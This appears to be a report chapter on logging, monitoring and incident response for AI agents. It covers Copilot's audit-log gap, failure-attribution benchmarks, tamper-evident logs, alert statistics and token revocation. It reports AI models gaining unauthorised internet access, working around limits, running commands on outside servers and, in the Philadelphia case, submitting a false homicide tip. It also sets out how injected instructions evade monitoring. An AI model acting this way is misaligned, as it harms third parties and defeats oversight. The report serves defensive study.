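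Logs also fail to show who did what when an agent's actions appear under an employee's name. Microsoft 365 avoids this by recording a "FileAccessed" event when an employee opens a file and a "CopilotInteraction" event when Copilot opens it for them. An investigator who searches only for "FileAccessed" will therefore miss the files that employees read through Copilot. Microsoft uses further event types for other companies' AI applications, depending on whether the customer has registered them.

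### The Copilot audit-log flaw

Copilot's entries in Microsoft's audit log were unreliable for at least part of 2025. On 4 July, Zack Korman, then at the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that it had opened the file.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could reproduce the omission just by asking Copilot for a summary without a link to the file. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that this produced an empty log entry. An employee about to join a competitor could have used the trick to read confidential files, though only those they were already allowed to open. Korman first encountered the problem by accident, so ordinary requests had probably left gaps in other companies' logs too.

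Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft the same day. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft still listed the report as one it was trying to reproduce. On 2 August, Microsoft said a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that Korman could publish the day after. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same weakness a year earlier.

Korman and Microsoft then disagreed about whether to tell customers. According to Korman, Microsoft first declined to assign a CVE number because the fix was automatic and customers did not need to act. That reason is weak, because Microsoft had assigned EchoLeak a number two months earlier even though its fix was also automatic. Microsoft then said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman accepts that this follows Microsoft's policy but considers the policy wrong. On 14 August, Microsoft told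 Korman it had no plans to disclose the flaw.

Korman has the better argument, because an automatic fix cannot restore entries that were never written. A hospital that relied on the log to see who had read patients' files needed to know that earlier records might be incomplete. Korman has no figures for how many customers or entries the flaw affected, and Microsoft's reasons are publicly known mainly from Korman's quotations.

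Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) tested Microsoft's fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or citing it. After the fix, the audit record listed the files Copilot had used. A company can test any assistant the same way by asking it to read a known file in several ways and checking that each read appears in the log.

The way to trigger the flaw suggests that the log depended on the references in Copilot's answer, though Korman's account does not establish the cause. In any pipeline, the component that opens a file should write the log entry, because the wording of a request can change what a model includes in its answer.

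### How many companies can audit every action

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 84% said they had visibility into how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) also reports that 70% let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier.

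The first two answers can both be true, because a company may know which databases an agent uses without having a record of each query. The 49% may be too high, because respondents were describing their own abilities and "every action" includes actions by agents the company has not discovered. In June 2025, for example, a Microsoft customer could have answered "yes" in good faith while its Copilot records had gaps.

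### Finding the step that went wrong

A complete trace may still leave the cause of a failure unclear. Researchers have therefore tested whether language models can identify the agent and step responsible from the record of a failed run. Zhang and colleagues released an early benchmark for this, Who&When, in 2025. Each case contains the task, the agents' full conversation, the correct answer and a label for the agent and step at fault. The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

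The result depends on what counts as the responsible step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a common definition:

*i*\* = the smallest *i* for which correcting step *i* would have turned the failure into a success

Suppose the contract checker misreads a price at step 12, the orchestrator accepts the answer at step 13 and the assistant overpays at step 15. Correcting any of these steps would have prevented the overpayment, so the definition selects step 12. The finance manager might still prefer to fix step 15, because a check there would also catch other mistakes.

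*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that this ambiguity explains why models' choice of step on Who&When looked almost random. It blames the assumption that each failure has one correct explanation, not the models' ability, and recommends collecting several diagnoses from different models. The objection is reasonable, but a test that accepts more answers is easier to pass, so a higher score does not by itself show that the diagnoses are useful.

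Scoring rules can greatly change the numbers. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark, reports both the share of exact matches and a looser score that accepts nearby steps. In a run of 50 steps, a random guess is exactly right 2% of the time but can fall within two steps of the right answer up to 10% of the time.

Newer benchmarks use deliberately inserted errors, which avoids some disputes about what caused a failure. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that Aegis-Bench, with 9,533 failed runs, also uses inserted errors.

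Inserted errors give more reliable labels, but they can leave clues about where they were inserted. *BLADE* (2026) removes the data containing these clues before comparing its own method with seven others. It also tests the methods without giving them the correct answer to the task, which is closer to a real investigation.

Success on these benchmarks would still be only indirect evidence that automatic diagnosis works for security. Aegis-Bench consists largely of mathematics, science and programming problems, where failure means a wrong answer, but an unauthorised payment may come from a run that completed its task correctly. A hidden instruction in the log could also mislead the model that reads it. For now, automatic diagnosis is most useful for deciding which steps a person should examine first.

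### A model's reasons and the real cause

A model's explanation for a payment may omit the real cause, even though reading it is the easiest way to investigate. EchoLeak's email, for example, asked Copilot to leave it out. Wang notes that agent traces do not expose a model's private reasoning either.

A stated reason is still a useful lead when other records can confirm it. If the assistant wrote that the invoice was on the approved list, the list's history can show whether that was true, but not whether the model acted for that reason.

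Replaying the task gives better evidence. The company can rerun the assistant in a closed environment, using the recorded documents and simulated tools, with and without the suspicious email. Each version needs several runs because the model's responses can vary. As a hypothetical example, if the wrong payment appeared in 18 of 20 runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, the email would almost certainly be the cause, whatever explanation the model gave. A replay may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

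### Full prompts, privacy and cost

A replay requires the full text that the model read. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave prompts, answers and the arguments of tool calls out of the trace unless the company turns them on. By default, a trace can therefore show that the assistant called the payment tool but not whom it paid or how much.

Holloran gives three reasons for the default. Prompts contain personal data, they can exceed the size limits of monitoring products, and those products often have looser access controls than the databases the text came from. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that an attacker who took over an administrator's account could search such logs for company secrets.

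Even logs without the full text can have legal consequences. Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave that a record of Copilot opening a file could lead the other side in a lawsuit to demand that file, even if Copilot opened it only briefly while searching for something else. This risk is a good reason to involve lawyers in deciding how long to keep logs, but it does not make a strong case for no longer recording which files an agent reads.

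A company can limit the trace to the few arguments that matter, such as the supplier, invoice number and amount, and a reference to the full text in a separate store. Only investigators would have access to that store, and the company could delete its contents earlier than the trace. However, nobody could replay an attack discovered after the deletion.

The volume of logged text adds to the cost. Suppose a company's 500 agents each make 2,000 model calls a day, with 80 kilobytes of text per call. Keeping all the text would take 80 gigabytes a day, or about 14.6 terabytes over six months. Keeping one kilobyte of selected fields per call would take about 183 gigabytes over the same period. Each call usually includes the earlier conversation, so storing repeated text only once would save much of the space needed for full logs.

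Monitoring systems often save money by keeping only a sample of traces. This works for measuring average delays but not for audits. If the company kept one trace in ten, there would be a 90% chance that the record of any given wrong payment was missing. The company should keep every trace that contains a payment, a message to an outsider or access to confidential data, and sample only the rest.

Price and retention can also depend on whose AI the company uses. Microsoft records Copilot activity automatically for customers with auditing turned on, but charges by use to log other companies' AI applications. It keeps those logs for 180 days, at least a day less than the six months that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

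### Logs that reveal tampering

An attacker who can edit the log can blame someone else. A hash chain makes such edits visible by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*)

H is a cryptographic hash function, the same kind that companies use to pin a tool's version. A chain for the disputed payment could look like this, with short invented hashes:

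| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk starts task 417 | 0000 | 7a3f |
| 2 | The payment service allows €6,200 | 7a3f | c21e |
| 3 | The bank confirms €6,200 | c21e | 58b0 |

If someone changes the amount in entry 2 to €2,600, its hash becomes, for example, 91d4. Entry 3 still contains c21e, so the mismatch reveals the edit. Deleting entry 2 would also leave entry 3 pointing to a hash that no longer exists.

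An attacker who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash so that the chain still matches, or delete the last entries. To detect this, the company has to regularly copy the latest hash to a system the attacker cannot change. If it does so every hour, the attacker could still rewrite anything added since the last copy without being detected.

The company can delete private text without breaking the hash chain if each log entry contains only a hash of that text. But an attacker could recover a short text, such as an amount or a bank account number, by hashing every possible value. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

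The chain also cannot prove that an entry is true or that the log is complete. A compromised harness could record a false request from the clerk, and the hash would protect that entry like any other. If Microsoft had put Copilot's audit records in a hash chain in 2025, every hash would have matched even though file names were missing.

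## Can misuse be detected and stopped in time?

A complete log can help stop misuse only if someone notices the problem while the agent is still working. This is hard when the credentials are genuine, as the Binance thieves' token was. If a hidden instruction makes the invoice assistant pay a disputed €6,200 invoice, the payment service records the assistant's valid token, a known supplier and an amount below the limit, just as it would for a payment the clerk wanted.

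An agent can also do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. At one €10,000 transfer every ten seconds, the invoice assistant could pay out €600,000 in the ten minutes an engineer might need to check an alert. Monitoring is a poor substitute for a daily cap, but it can catch harm that stays under the cap, such as a long series of small overpayments.

### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to define

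Security teams often compare an account's activity with a baseline of what is usual for that account. An employee's baseline might include working hours, location and the number of files opened in an hour. An agent that opens 300 contracts in ten minutes at 3 a.m. from a cloud server would look like data theft by all of these measures, even if a clerk had scheduled the job. Conventional software has a narrower baseline because it repeats the same calls in the same order. An agent picks its own steps, so an unfamiliar sequence may be a sensible response to an unusual invoice. A new version of the model can also abruptly change the agent's usual behavior.

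Uneven workloads make misuse harder to detect. Suppose the invoice assistant reads 20 contracts on each of 19 working days and 400 on the last day of the month, when it reviews every supplier. The average is 39 a day, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the days vary, is about 83. A common rule raises an alert at three standard deviations above the average, here about 287 contracts. An attacker could read 250 contracts on an ordinary day without triggering an alert, while the genuine month-end review would trigger one.

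Comparing the agent's activity with its task works better. Checking an invoice normally means reading one contract, so an agent that read 250 contracts to check 20 invoices would stand out, while one that read 400 contracts to review 400 suppliers would not. The company needs traces that link each read to a task. Even then, it may miss a single wrong payment that looks like all the others.

### Rules, anomaly detection and a second model

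A fixed rule might raise an alert whenever the reference line of a payment contains anything except an invoice number. Such a rule gives the same result every time, and a responder can see why it fired, but it misses whatever its author did not foresee. A search for exact markers would have caught 46% of the leaks in Ma and colleagues' experiment. In a different kind of task, the rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for AgentSpec caught 87% of risky code.

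Anomaly detection flags activity that differs from a baseline, so it can find misuse that nobody foresaw. However, unusual activity is often harmless. Anomaly detection can also miss an attacker who copies a few contracts a day, and it treats any misuse already under way when the company records the baseline as normal.

A second model can check whether an action fits the assigned task, for example whether renewing a subscription is part of paying approved invoices, but it may flag legitimate actions or miss misuse. Companies already use AI to detect intrusions. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, used its own AI models to detect a July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI models undergoing tests.

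Whether a review can prevent harm depends partly on when it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors models during tests. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Checking actions before they run can prevent harm, but it slows every action, and each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. A later review can examine the whole trace but can only limit the damage.

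A person needs context to judge an alert, whichever method raises it. OpenAI recommends combining records from the access gateway, the machine and the harness. Gateway records show what the agent attempted, machine records show the state of the agent and its software, and harness records can help explain the purpose.

### Ten harmful calls in a million

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, of which ten are harmful. Its monitoring detects 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It therefore raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. In general:

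share of alerts that are true = *hd* ÷ (*hd* + (*n* − *h*)*f*)

Here *n* is the number of calls, *h* the number of harmful ones, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. In this example, 0.9% of alerts are true, or about one in 112. At five minutes each, checking all the alerts would take 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people. Perfect detection would add one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate by 90% would remove about 900 false ones.

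Some kinds of misuse may be very rare. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two per million completions (single model responses). That figure excludes any transfers the monitoring missed.

Results from a test with many harmful cases can therefore look much better than results in daily use. AgentSpec's abstract reports that, for a household robot, 71% of hazards were caught and 4% of interventions were unnecessary. If half the test cases were hazardous, the false-alarm rate would be about 3.3%. At these rates, a million calls with ten harmful ones would produce about seven true alerts and 33,000 false ones.

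A company can reduce the load by screening only consequential actions. OpenAI puts changes to live systems, movements of sensitive data, and significant external or financial actions in this category. Suppose these make up 10,000 of the million calls and include eight of the ten harmful ones:

| | Screen every call | Screen consequential actions |
|---|---|---|
| Calls screened | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
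| Harmful calls among them | 10 | 8 |
| True alerts | 9 | About 7 |
| False alerts | About 1,000 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 0.9% | 42% |
| Harmful calls missed | 1 | About 3 |

One person could check these 17 alerts in an hour and a half. However, two more cases of misuse would go undetected, possibly including an agent reading a board paper it did not need. The company would have to prevent those with tighter permissions. The false-alarm rate may also rise, because a legitimate payment looks more like a fraudulent one than a routine database search does. If the rate were 1%, there would be 100 false alerts, and only about one alert in 15 would be true.

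Another option is to screen in stages. After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, the records of model runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

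Finding all four is encouraging but doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the search missed. The second scan can't catch anything the first one drops. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had to check 9,200 false alarms.

A company can estimate its own detection rate by planting harmless test cases. If monitoring catches 45 of 50, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. The test has to include the people who respond, because if software flags 90% of cases and staff correctly act on 80% of those, the company stops only 72%. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) notes a similar gap in its own testing, in which testers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system but not the full system.

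### The false police tip

Misuse can go unnoticed for months even at a company that develops the models and keeps the transcripts. Anthropic's first search, in July 2026, covered about 141,000 test runs and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed those transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

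In October, Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It said Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data and worked around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

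The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but did not rule out sending forms.

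Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, after 72 days. It told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), although Anthropic's report gives the date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had been unaware of the tip until then because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter limited the harm, but it also kept the tip from detectives who might have questioned it.

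A monitor looking for break-ins could easily miss this case, because the model submitted a false tip to a police website through a public form. A rule that held every form submission for review would have caught the tip before the website received it. Anthropic attributes most of the other cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, but Anthropic thinks this tip was probably example content for the task. A monitor therefore has to check the model's actions as well as look for signs of bad intent.

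Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline or stopped them, began moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment, and changed its training. It also built new tools, which blocked all the described cases in tests. This is weak evidence that the tools would block future cases, because Anthropic already knew what the described ones looked like. Disconnecting tests from the internet is more dependable, but a company whose agent needs email and a payment service cannot fully disconnect it.

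Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the disclosure showed the need for independent verification. The January incident supports this view, since the search missed it and Anthropic noticed the gap only while preparing transcripts for an outside organisation.

### When a token outlives the agent

Once someone has confirmed an alert, the company has to stop the task and revoke the authority behind it. Suppose a malicious connector copies the invoice assistant's token for the contract archive. The token is valid for an hour and works for anyone who holds it:

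| Time | What happens | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assistant receives the token | Nothing yet |
| 10:05 | The connector sends a copy to an outside server | Read contracts |
| 10:12 | Monitoring raises an alert | Read contracts |
| 10:20 | An engineer stops the assistant | Read contracts |
| 11:00 | The token expires | Nothing more with this token |

After 10:20, the company's dashboard would show no running task, but the thief could keep reading contracts for another 40 minutes, enough for 400 at ten a minute. If the engineer had also made the archive reject the token at 10:20, the reading would have stopped then. If an archive checks only a token's signature and expiry, the company needs another way to block a stolen token, such as a list of rejected tokens at a gateway in front of the archive.

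The company also has to stop the token service from issuing new tokens to the assistant. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the harness could request a replacement. OpenAI adds that responders should verify that these measures have worked at every affected service.

### Containment, repair and drills

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. It advises removing only the capability that poses the risk. If the only problem is a wrong payment, the company could disable the payment tool and let the assistant keep looking up invoices. If an attacker may control the harness itself, the company has to isolate the whole assistant and replace every credential it could reach.

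Automatic containment is fast, but it can stop legitimate work when an alarm is false. In the earlier example, a system that ended a task at every alert could interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a day. OpenAI therefore limits automatic responses to clearly bounded steps that people have approved in advance, and leaves serious or ambiguous incidents to human responders. Holding one suspicious payment for review would be a better step to automate than closing the finance department's mailbox.

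Responders then have to find out whether data left the company. For the invoice assistant, they would list the contracts it read and compare them with its emails, network connections, model requests and payment reference lines. If the connector sent out an encrypted file whose contents nobody can recover, the company should assume the file may include anything the connector could read.

Repair takes more than restarting the agent. The manufacturer might need to recover money, correct the approved list, delete instructions planted in the assistant's memory and remove the connector from every other agent that uses it. The team should write down in advance the conditions for letting the assistant resume. After the incident, the team can turn the case into a permanent test so that a later update does not reintroduce the same weakness.

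OpenAI recommends running drills before an agent gets broad autonomy, including scenarios with a compromised capability and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. The manufacturer could plant a fake contract and have a test connector send it to an address the company controls. The team would record when the first alert arrived, when the task stopped and when the archive last accepted the token. Running the drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would also show whether anyone on duty is allowed to switch off payments.

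### What a customer cannot see or stop

If a provider runs the agent, the customer may lack both the evidence and the controls that its responders need:

| Task during an incident | Company runs the harness | Provider runs the harness |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the agent's steps | Read the harness's log | Use whatever trace the provider releases |
| Find where data went | Check the company's network records | Ask the provider about connections from its servers |
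| Stop the agent | End the process | Use the provider's stop control or contact its support staff |
| Revoke access to company systems | Revoke the tokens | Revoke the tokens or disable the connection |
| Remove copied data | Delete it from the company's servers | Ask the provider to delete it |

The fourth task matters most in an emergency, because the customer can do it without the provider. If the contract archive rejects the agent's token, the agent cannot read more contracts there, even if it is still running. But the agent may already hold copies and could keep sending them to other services from the provider's servers. The customer's network records would not show that traffic, as in the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's research agent.

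A stop button may also end only the visible conversation while a sub-agent or a scheduled job continues. The customer can test this by starting a harmless task that writes the time to a file every minute, pressing the button, and checking whether new entries appear. A provider may reasonably refuse to share its internal logs in full, because they could expose other customers' data or details of its security, but it can still give the customer the records of that customer's own tasks.

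When a provider operates the relevant controls, OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence it can supply. A contract can specify which records the provider must release, how quickly it must stop an agent on request and how soon it must report an incident. But a reporting deadline usually starts only when the provider discovers the problem. In the Philadelphia case, a rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would have saved about eight of the 81 days.
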